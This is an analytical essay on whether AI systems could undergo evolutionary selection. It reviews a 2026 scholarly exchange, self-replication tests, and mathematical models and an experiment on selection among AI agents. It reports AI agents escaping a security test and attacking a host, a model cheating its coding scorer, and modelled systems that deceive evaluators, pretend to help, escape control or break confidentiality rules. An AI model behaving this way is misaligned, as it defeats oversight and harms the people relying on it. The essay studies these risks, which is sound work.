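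Boudry and Friederich's reassurance also depends on humans controlling how AI systems are copied. A domesticated animal that escapes and chooses its own mates has gone *feral*, and so would an AI system that copied itself without supervision. If such systems varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich expect that they would evolve the traits Hendrycks fears, including resistance to being switched off. They add that intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, which would not be blind selection. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because the systems' plans might not take human interests into account.

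### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, which correspond to breeding, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond to selection in the wild. They argue that in ecosystems even very simple replicators reliably evolve cheating and parasitism.

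The best-known example is Tierra, a computer world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He started it with a self-copying program of 80 instructions, and the copies competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared, although nobody had designed them. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely decide which of those agents have offspring. He condensed the essay into *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal. In it, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous,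 but calls the claim that we are close to it "overstated".

In their *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

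In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution has downsides too. For example, he attributes tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth to the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. This is a fair objection to precaution as a general rule, but it has less force when the possible harm is permanent and much larger than the forgone benefit. Boudry allows for such exceptions and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

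Both sides therefore agree on the most obvious policy, but they may disagree on how much further to go. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry and his co-authors want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". That would seem to rule out *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and change.

Any such rule would also need a way to tell breeding from wild selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. This seems sensible, because the same model might be harmless in a chat window but much more dangerous in a program that can rent computers and start new copies.

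### Who controls copying now?

The two sides describe the present differently partly because they mean different things by control. Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Hobbyists, companies and criminals all copy and modify open-weight models, and each selects for something different. A developer may select for docility, and then a website may select for keeping users' attention and a hacker for getting past filters.

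Boudry replies that having many breeders is not the same as having none. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without any central plan. He also thinks varied selection criteria make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction, just as different breeders produced very different dogs.

He is right that this isn't blind selection, but people choosing separately don't choose the overall result, as with Darwin's fantail pigeons. If a million users each prefer the more flattering of two assistants, their choices could together make assistants much more flattering than any user would like. The assistants wouldn't have to be selfish for this to happen, since they would spread only because people liked them.

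People could also lose some control over selection without any AI system escaping. If a company lets its AI agents decide which other models to use for parts of a job, a model's success depends partly on those agents' choices. This would not be wild selection, because people would still own every computer and could stop any of the agents, but they would no longer set all the selection criteria themselves.

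### Can AI systems copy themselves?

AI systems could evolve in the wild only if they could copy themselves, and there is some evidence that they can. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they broke into a computer and copied themselves onto it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its tests of the skills needed for self-replication. However, it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and it judged that an attempt would probably fail in real conditions. Models have become considerably more capable since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

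In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay took this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral systems had collapsed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined it. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

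The incident was a serious failure of containment, but it is weaker evidence of selection in the wild, because the agents were apparently pursuing a score that people had set, and their success didn't depend on how many descendants they left. Müller and colleagues accept that the abilities they cite did not come from evolution in the wild, but they worry that systems with these abilities could start such evolution.

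### How much does an escape matter?

Escapes matter even when every known one has died out, because an escaped copy may produce a variant that spreads faster than people can delete it. Suppose that each escaped copy makes 0.9 further copies on average before somebody deletes it. Without such a variant, the line will die out after making about nine further copies on average. If one new copy in a thousand is such a variant, 100 separate escapes have a little under a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one. Quicker deletion helps a good deal. If each copy made only 0.5 further copies on average, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

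Attempts to remove an established population can make it harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose that a million copies are running, 100 of them have a change that protects them from a deletion program, and each run of the program removes 99 per cent of the others. After three runs, nearly all the remaining copies are protected.

| Runs of the program | Ordinary copies | Protected copies | Share protected |
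|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The program has removed nearly all the copies, but it is now almost useless against the rest. If they multiply again, the new population will also be protected against it. Boudry accepts this argument and expects a long arms race in which people develop new defences and neither side wins permanently.

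Boudry's main evidence is computer viruses, which he calls a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s. Viruses and worms have had billions of machines to infect, and some change their own code to avoid detection, but they have not taken over the internet or come close to destroying civilisation.

The best answer comes from his own paper with Friederich, which lists most computer viruses as marginal cases because they have no source of variation. Viruses that rewrite their code mostly change their appearance and don't become better at anything else. When a virus does improve, a programmer has usually improved it. So in these decades programmers have competed with other programmers, with very little evolution on either side. An AI system that could write and test its own improvements would be a different opponent because it wouldn't need a programmer to improve it.

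Boudry's case is stronger on hardware. A virus can hide in a small file, but a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run in the usual way. One of his readers pointed out that the owners of these processors would probably notice them running something else. Smaller models can run on a laptop, so the systems that could hide most easily would generally be less capable. Defenders will lose some of this advantage if smaller models keep improving. But they will have capable AI systems too, and Boudry expects to use tame ones to hunt the feral ones.

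He also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That is mostly true of parasites and hosts that have evolved together, but newly introduced parasites can do far more damage. The chytrid fungus, which people spread around the world by trading live amphibians, has probably wiped out dozens of species. A feral AI system would also be new to its surroundings. But it might depend on people to supply electricity and repair its computers, in which case killing them would destroy its own habitat.

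### Can breeding produce traits that nobody wanted?

Breeding can have unwanted results, such as lameness in meat chickens. Boudry and Friederich also mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. The disagreement is about whether breeding could make AI systems harder to control.

Müller and colleagues argue that animal breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or milk, which had little effect on whether people could control the animals. AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and nobody needs to outwit it to switch it off. An agent that can write code, send messages and use other computers has many more ways to interfere with its owner, if it has any reason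 to.

Boudry sees no such reason in current systems. In biology, he says, a deceptive trait spreads because it benefits the genes behind it. A language model in use gains nothing when it misleads someone, and its apparent deceptions mostly imitate human writing. This is a good reason not to assume that the model wants to survive. Unwanted behaviour is still possible, because training can reinforce a misleading answer that scores well, even if it does nothing for the model's survival. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is an example.

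Companies respond to such behaviour by retraining their models, and Boudry counts this as successful domestication. It can be, if the companies notice the behaviour. Müller and colleagues point out that as systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by what they do rather than how they work, and that such tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe once in a million tasks. It has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100,000 test tasks without one, but if people then use it for a billion tasks, they should expect about a thousand.

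Boudry answers that breeders chose dogs for their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a breeder who misjudged a dog endangered only a few people, whereas a company can run the same faulty model on millions of computers at once.

Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness to pass their tests. They call this explanation of selfishness circular, because the system must already be selfish to want to hide it. They are right that selection wouldn't explain where the selfishness came from. But ordinary training might have produced it by accident, and selection could then preserve it if the tests removed only the systems that hid it badly. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without any gradual evolution of selfishness, though natural selection would not then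 be the cause.

### Could people and AI systems become one unit?

The exchange mostly treats people and AI systems as separate populations. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that they might become so dependent on each other that selection would act on them together. Something similar has happened several times in the history of life. For example, mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Mitochondria now reproduce only within their host cells, and the two succeed or fail largely together.

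An earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes changes in how living things store and pass on information from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Writing and computers clearly belong to the first group. A joint human and AI individual would belong to the second, and would require much more than people relying on AI every day. Families or other groups would have to pass on particular AI systems along with their genes or customs, and these combinations of people and AI would have to differ in how well they survived and reproduced.

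Little of this is true now. A person can change assistants in a few minutes, and one model serves millions of people, so its future hardly depends on how many children any of them have. A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that a person with an AI system may already be the real unit of selection, and Boudry replied that people have always used tools. The suggestion helps in thinking about misuse, since a swindler with a good AI system may do better than either would alone. But if the swindler switches to a better system next year, the partnership ends without reproducing.

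A lasting union could give AI systems a reason to keep people alive, but it might not be good for us. The bacteria that became mitochondria have survived for well over a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.

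## Models and experiments on selection among AI systems

Comparisons with dogs, viruses and mitochondria can suggest what selection might do to AI systems, but we can't use them to measure how much the outcome depends on who allocates computing power, how well people judge the systems they use, or how often many systems fail together. In 2026 researchers published several mathematical models that vary these factors one at a time, and an experiment in which the instructions given to real AI agents evolved.

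### Programs that design their successors

Harris models AI systems that write the next generation of AI systems. Each program's code fixes its probabilities of producing various successors, and people can't change them. But people decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. People therefore control selection, as breeders do, but not variation.

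In the model, the possible programs form a branching tree, and a lineage never returns to a design it has left. This is a reasonable simplification, because the number of programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that shares almost nothing with it.

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting with one copy of each, after ten generations A's lineage has 3 members and B's has 512. Harris therefore compares lineages by their *lineage exponent*, the factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. This is the geometric mean over time of the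 average fitness of the lineage's members in each generation. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because everything it produces also belongs to the ancestor's lineage, but it can easily have a lower one. In one of Harris's examples, a program with a fitness of 1 is equally likely to produce a successor with a fitness of ½ or 1½. The next step raises or lowers fitness by ¼, the one after that by ⅛, and so on. A lineage that starts with the worse successor can't get above 1, while one that starts with the better successor can approach 2. The worse successor's lineage therefore dwindles to a negligible share of the population, however good its later designs are.

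### Why fitness can fall, and what locking adds

Nothing in the model so far ensures that fitness rises. If each program can write only one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than the last, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness can fall towards zero. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI system to design less intelligent successors, but a worse design may sometimes be a necessary step towards a better one. Mean fitness can also fall in biology when offspring differ from their parents, and in this model the differences can be very large.

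One precaution is to give every program at least some probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, perhaps by proposing an exact copy. The population's long-run growth rate then can't fall below η × f*, where f* is the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. This guarantee is weak, since with η at 10 per cent and f* at 3 it allows the population to shrink by up to 70 per cent per generation. Mean fitness can also still rise and fall indefinitely.

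*Locking*, a stronger condition, requires at least a fraction η of each program's successors to be copies that will only ever copy themselves. If f* is finite, mean fitness then converges to f*. Suppose that f* is 3 and η is 5 per cent. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 3 triple in every generation. Programs that keep redesigning themselves lose at least 5 per cent of their successors to locking, so they multiply by at most 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. The locked copies therefore gain on them by about 5 per cent per generation, which compounds to 169-fold after a hundred generations.

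The population therefore reaches the best available fitness, but by then nearly all its members are locked copies that no longer improve. It resembles an archive more than the usual picture of runaway self-improvement. Archives seem to help in practice. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, did worse when it built only on its latest agent.

Locking guarantees much less if fitness has no upper limit. Each new design may then be so much fitter than everything before it that its successors far outnumber all the older locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless. Suppose that 10 per cent of a program's successors are locked copies, 1 per cent are the next, much fitter design, and the rest don't work. Nearly 89 per cent of the population may then be useless at any time, even though mean fitness is growing without limit.

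A system can also have high fitness without being useful to people. Harris shows that, with locking and a limit on fitness, the expected usefulness of the population settles at the level typical of the fittest programs, which may be high or low. The result also requires that no single program can do unlimited harm. Locking makes unfit programs rare but doesn't eliminate them, so it offers little reassurance if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

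### When fooling the evaluator adds to fitness

People who decide which AI systems get computing power can make mistakes, and some systems may be good at causing them. Harris models this by making fitness the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators. The deception need not be intentional and can be any trait that earns a system a better rating than it deserves.

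Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 4. The highest possible fitness is then 14, which requires the maximum of both. Under locking, mean fitness approaches 14, so capability and deception must both approach their maximum.

This conclusion follows almost immediately from assuming that successors inherit the two traits independently and that neither trait interferes with the other. If fooling evaluators used computing power that a program needed for its work, and each unit of deception reduced capability by two units, selection would favour honest programs. Nobody knows whether assuming interference or no interference is closer to the truth, and it probably depends on the work.

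Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still exploit faults in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This may help, but perhaps less than hoped. Ofria's self-copying programs got past an automatic test, and the Anthropic model that learned to cheat its scorer also misbehaved in other ways, so a habit of exploiting tests may spread to other behaviour.

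The model also omits much of real AI development. Its programs can't communicate, respond to what people or rival programs do, or merge their code. Its tree structure can't represent a system that borrows from a competitor, although AI developers borrow from each other all the time.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on agents that run on a real language model. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

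Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. What happened next depended on the market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and the length of the answer didn't matter.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for each token it wrote. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and produces.

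An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced. Claude created the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, with instructions to vary it but no hint about what would improve it. The agents didn't know they were in a market, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have been scheming.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times for 25 rounds. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no payments or bankruptcies. In each round of this condition, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

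| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In each market, the agents came to do what the market rewarded. In the accuracy market, an agent had to get 80 per cent of its answers right to break even. The average agent lost about 215 units in the first round and gained about 70 in the last. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so selection would probably have shortened the answers further with more rounds.

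Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured accurate agents, so the starting figures alone are a poor baseline. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but rewriting may tend to produce more elaborate prompts, which make the model write more and get more answers right. In the Price equation, this would be an effect of transmission, not selection. Final accuracy was 27 percentage points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, and 57 points lower in the token market. Both differences were significant, as was the token market's lower token use, but the accuracy market's higher token use was not. The neutral condition may also exaggerate how much rewriting contributed to the accuracy market's improvement, because it replaced two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced fewer than one on average.

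The most interesting result is the collapse of accuracy in the token market, where selection did not target accuracy directly. Accuracy was a *correlated trait*, one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection, in this case token use. A model that writes out the steps of a long multiplication is more likely to get it right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection hadn't created the link.

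The inherited material is plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from just one of the original 20, which never happened in the neutral condition.

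The experiment shows that simple payment rules are enough to produce a bad result that no agent aimed at, but not how common such results are. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, adjusted some settings after a pilot run, and deliberately chose two traits they already knew were linked. The agents didn't trade or communicate. The token market paid as much for wrong answers as for right ones, whereas a real customer who checked the answers would soon stop buying from a silent calculator. The result is therefore most relevant to work that customers can't or don't check.

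### Helping people as insurance

In the token market, selection removed accuracy because it was expensive. Lo and Zhao ask when selection would instead keep a behaviour that uses up resources but benefits people. In their model of coexistence, an instance of an AI system (a fixed amount of computing power) can either spend a fraction c of its resources on helping people or put everything into copying itself.

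Even when AI systems depend on people, selection favours helping people only if they treat the helpers better than other systems. If helpful systems make people more numerous and prosperous, people can support more AI systems of every kind, including those that do nothing for them. A lineage that helps then gains no advantage over its rivals, which benefit equally without the effort of helping.

In the model, helping matters most after a failure. Instances of one lineage share parameters, hardware and suppliers, so a single fault can disable them all, and they then need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore instances that have helped, helping works as insurance against such a fault. The calculation resembles the one for animals that can nest in a valley or on a plateau, where a lineage grows fastest if some of its members nest in each place.

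Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment. Let s be the probability that people restore an instance that has helped, and 1 − s the probability that they restore one that hasn't. Let h be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. In the fastest-growing lineage, the share of instances that help is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

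or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Suppose failures occur in 5 per cent of cycles and helping costs 10 per cent of an instance's resources. If people always identify the helpers correctly and the lineage can't repair itself, half of its instances help. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, the share falls to 45 per cent. If the lineage can also do a fifth as much repair as people can, it falls to 24 per cent.

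The formula gives thresholds beyond which selection favours no helping at all. The table keeps the cost of helping at 10 per cent.

| Chance of failure per cycle | Largest share that can help | Accuracy people need if the lineage can't repair itself | Self-repair that ends helping even if people are always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% of people's capacity |
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
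| 10% | 100% | 66% | 111% |

Engineers who make AI systems more reliable also make insurance against failure less valuable, because a lineage that rarely fails gains little from giving up resources for help in recovering.

People can also reward helpers in normal times. If they identify helpers correctly 95 per cent of the time, a reward of about 11 per cent of an instance's normal resources offsets what the instance loses by helping, and selection then favours a lineage in which every instance helps. This seems closer to current practice, since companies expand the models that customers pay for. This approach works only to the extent that customers can recognise what is good for people, including non-customers.

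### How the insurance loses its value

A lineage could use its own resources for repairs. If helping is 95 per cent accurate and takes 10 per cent of resources, as above, and a full restoration by people counts as 1, each unit of resources put into helping yields 9 units of extra restoration. If a unit put into backup systems yields more than 9, the fastest-growing lineage puts all its insurance into backups and stops helping entirely. Lo and Zhao find no gradual decline in helping, because a lineage grows fastest by putting all its insurance into whichever kind yields more restoration per unit.

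Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people are always right about who helped, failures occur in 5 per cent of cycles, and a lineage can do a fifth as much repair as people can. The best share of helpers is then 31 per cent. If the number of instances doubles while people's total capacity for repair stays the same, people can do half as much repair per instance, and the best share falls to 12 per cent. A second doubling reduces it to zero.

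People may also stop checking which AI systems have helped, because checking takes effort and those who never check still benefit from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao model this as selection among humans, in which people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't. Checking dies out if the benefits are completely shared, but it can last if people who check keep some extra benefit and enough people already do it. This is hard to take seriously as biology, since the model fits between 25 and 120 AI generations into one human generation. But companies and governments are also tempted to leave the checking to others, and they can stop checking within a year.

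### Enough help for selection, too little for people

Selection can favour some helpfulness and still leave people worse off. In Lo and Zhao's equation for human population growth, helpful AI instances raise the growth rate and unhelpful ones lower it, and both effects get stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If an unhelpful instance does as much harm as a helpful one does good, and these effects eventually become much larger than the population's natural growth, about half of all instances must be helpful to keep the human population from declining.

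In the earlier example, where people were right 95 per cent of the time and the lineage had some ability to repair itself, the lineage had only 24 per cent. Helping persists in that lineage indefinitely. But if AI systems can also outgrow people without human assistance, the human population shrinks towards zero.

In the model, people are safer if AI systems can't repair themselves at all. When the human population declines, people can restore fewer AI instances, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The AI systems then do less harm, and the human population can recover. The AI systems' dependence on people therefore limits the harm even when it doesn't produce enough help.

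Between these cases, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which a larger human population can do more repairs, which makes helping people more worthwhile for AI systems, and that help in turn benefits people. They ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same starting position, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of the runs. The AI population suffered five failures in the first human generation of one run that went well for people, and one failure in the same period of a run that went badly, where AI systems became too numerous before enough of them were helping.

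These results identify conditions under which an outcome would occur and don't forecast whether it will. Lo and Zhao assume, rather than derive, the harm that unhelpful systems do to the size of the human population, and they acknowledge that the important quantities are hard to estimate.

### Penalties that favour pretence

People can currently restrict the copying of systems that don't help, which is more direct than deciding what to repair. Lo and Zhao compare four types under such a penalty: systems that look after themselves, systems that help, systems that pretend to help, and systems that copy themselves outside human control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. The table shows growth relative to a system with none of these reductions and no penalty.

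| Penalty on systems judged unhelpful | Self-directed | Helps | Pretends | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Real helpers do best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't make up for what they lose by helping, and a stronger one puts them at a disadvantage because evaluators sometimes punish real helpers by mistake but always pass a good pretender.

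Better evaluation removes the upper limit. If evaluators misjudged fewer than about one system in eighteen, helping would beat pretending even under the harshest penalty. But this holds only if pretending takes more from a system than helping does. If pretending took 8 per cent and helping took 10, no penalty would make helping win. In Harris's model, deception takes nothing from a system, which is why it reaches its maximum there.

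Good behaviour that people have enforced may also disappear when they stop enforcing it. Suppose helpful systems leave 5 per cent fewer copies per AI generation than self-directed ones, people restore systems without regard to whether they helped, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one. After one human generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of what it was. The change can be much slower if people still favour helpers somewhat. In three simulated cases, the average share of helping was still at least 87 per cent after one human generation, but it was falling towards levels between 20 and 48 per cent. A population of AI systems that behaves well shortly after restrictions end may therefore not continue to do so.

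### Tasks and rules of conduct

Lo and Zhao's instances choose between helping people and copying themselves. Brennan and colleagues consider a conflict that today's assistants already face, between completing a task and following a rule, such as when a user asks an assistant to send someone a confidential document. In each generation, the environment rewards either completing the task or obeying the rule. The rewarded choice is the same for every copy of the agent, and only copies that made that choice reproduce.

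As with the nesting animals, a lineage grows fastest when its copies choose the task as often as the environment rewards it. Brennan and colleagues ask how an agent could come to behave this way when nobody knows in advance how often the environment will reward the task.

Training on the task alone doesn't work. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, agents that always complete them multiply faster than all others. When these agents move to an environment that rewards following the rule one time in five, they survive for five generations on average. Doing well in such a test is therefore no evidence that agents will do well outside it.

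A designer might instead give the agent fixed weights for the value of the task and the importance of the rule. In one of the numerical examples, people never reward breaking an important rule, whatever the task is worth. With the best possible fixed weights, the probability that the agent breaks it is

1/(1 + e^(2.98C − 2.18T))

where C is the importance of the rule and T the value of the task. If C is 2.5, the probability is 0.5 per cent when T is 1, 29 per cent when T is 3, and 97 per cent when T is 5. An urgent enough request gets the document sent. Setting the weight on the task to zero would prevent this, but the agent would then never choose the task more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

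An agent can also learn from experience in each kind of situation. If it has met a situation n times and the environment rewarded the task k times, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + k)/(2 + n)

After 139 requests to send such a document, none of them rewarded, the probability is 1 in 141 (0.7 per cent), however urgent the next request is. Brennan and colleagues call this *socialization* when people provide the rewards. In a simulation with 144 kinds of situation, the learning agent overtook the best fixed weights after meeting each kind about nine times.

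An agent can also unlearn what it has learned. If the same agent then enters a test environment that rewards sending the document every time, it sends the document about 10 per cent of the time after 14 such experiences and half the time after 139. An agent that counted only its last 20 experiences would send it half the time after ten. Experience wouldn't erode a built-in prohibition in this way, but it couldn't correct a mistaken one either. Brennan and colleagues therefore think that prohibitions suit cases where one violation would be very harmful and the designer is confident about the rule. They illustrate some of these effects with small neural networks and don't claim that deployed language models learn in the same way.

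The learning agent also reproduces people's mistakes. If evaluators wrongly reward breaking a rule one time in twenty, the agent will learn to break it just as often. When evaluators only disagree, dividing the copies between two actions protects the lineage, but it still doesn't protect the person whose document a few of the copies send out.

### Who sets fitness, and what researchers could test

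The models and the experiment differ in what determines fitness, and the main result of each depends most on one assumption.

| | What determines fitness | What varies | Crucial assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | The computing power that people allocate | Whole programs | Capability and deception pass on independently |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Payment rules that researchers fixed in advance | Prompts | In the token market, nobody rejects wrong answers |
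| Lo and Zhao | Shared failures, and whom people restore | The share of instances that help | AI systems need people after a failure |
| Brennan and colleagues | The verdicts of people or an automatic scorer | How often copies put the task before the rule | Every copy faces the same verdict |

People start with a large influence over fitness in all four studies, so the studies are more informative about breeding with imperfect criteria than about selection in the wild. Lo and Zhao's account of what happens after people lose control of copying comes closest to wild selection.

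The market experiment is the easiest to extend. If correlated traits explain its result, charging for tokens should do little harm on tasks where writing more doesn't improve the answer. A market that charges for both tokens and errors should also keep accuracy high if tokens are cheap enough. At a tenth of a unit per token and 500 units per error, agents like those that evolved in the accuracy market would gain about 26 units a round, while the silent calculators would lose about 366.

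To test Harris's prediction about deception, researchers could run the same self-improving coding agent twice, once with human raters deciding which versions to build on and once with automatic tests. A measure of ability that plays no part in selection would show how far each version's rating exceeds what it can do. Harris's prediction implies that this excess would grow faster under human raters. If it grew equally fast under automatic tests, Harris's proposed remedy would be doing little good.

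Anyone with access to a language model could test a prediction that follows from Brennan and colleagues' distinction between fixed weights and learning. They could give the model requests that would require breaking the same rule and differ only in how much is at stake in the task. If the model breaks the rule more often as the stakes rise, it is behaving like an agent with fixed weights, and its good behaviour on ordinary requests gives little reassurance about extraordinary ones.

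Lo and Zhao's thresholds are harder to test. In a simulated population with a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, helpful behaviour should disappear when people identify helpers less than about 74 per cent of the time, but confirming this would mainly check the mathematics. Whether the mechanism matters outside a simulation depends on how often a single fault disables a whole family of models, and on whether the people doing the repairs consider which models had benefited anyone.
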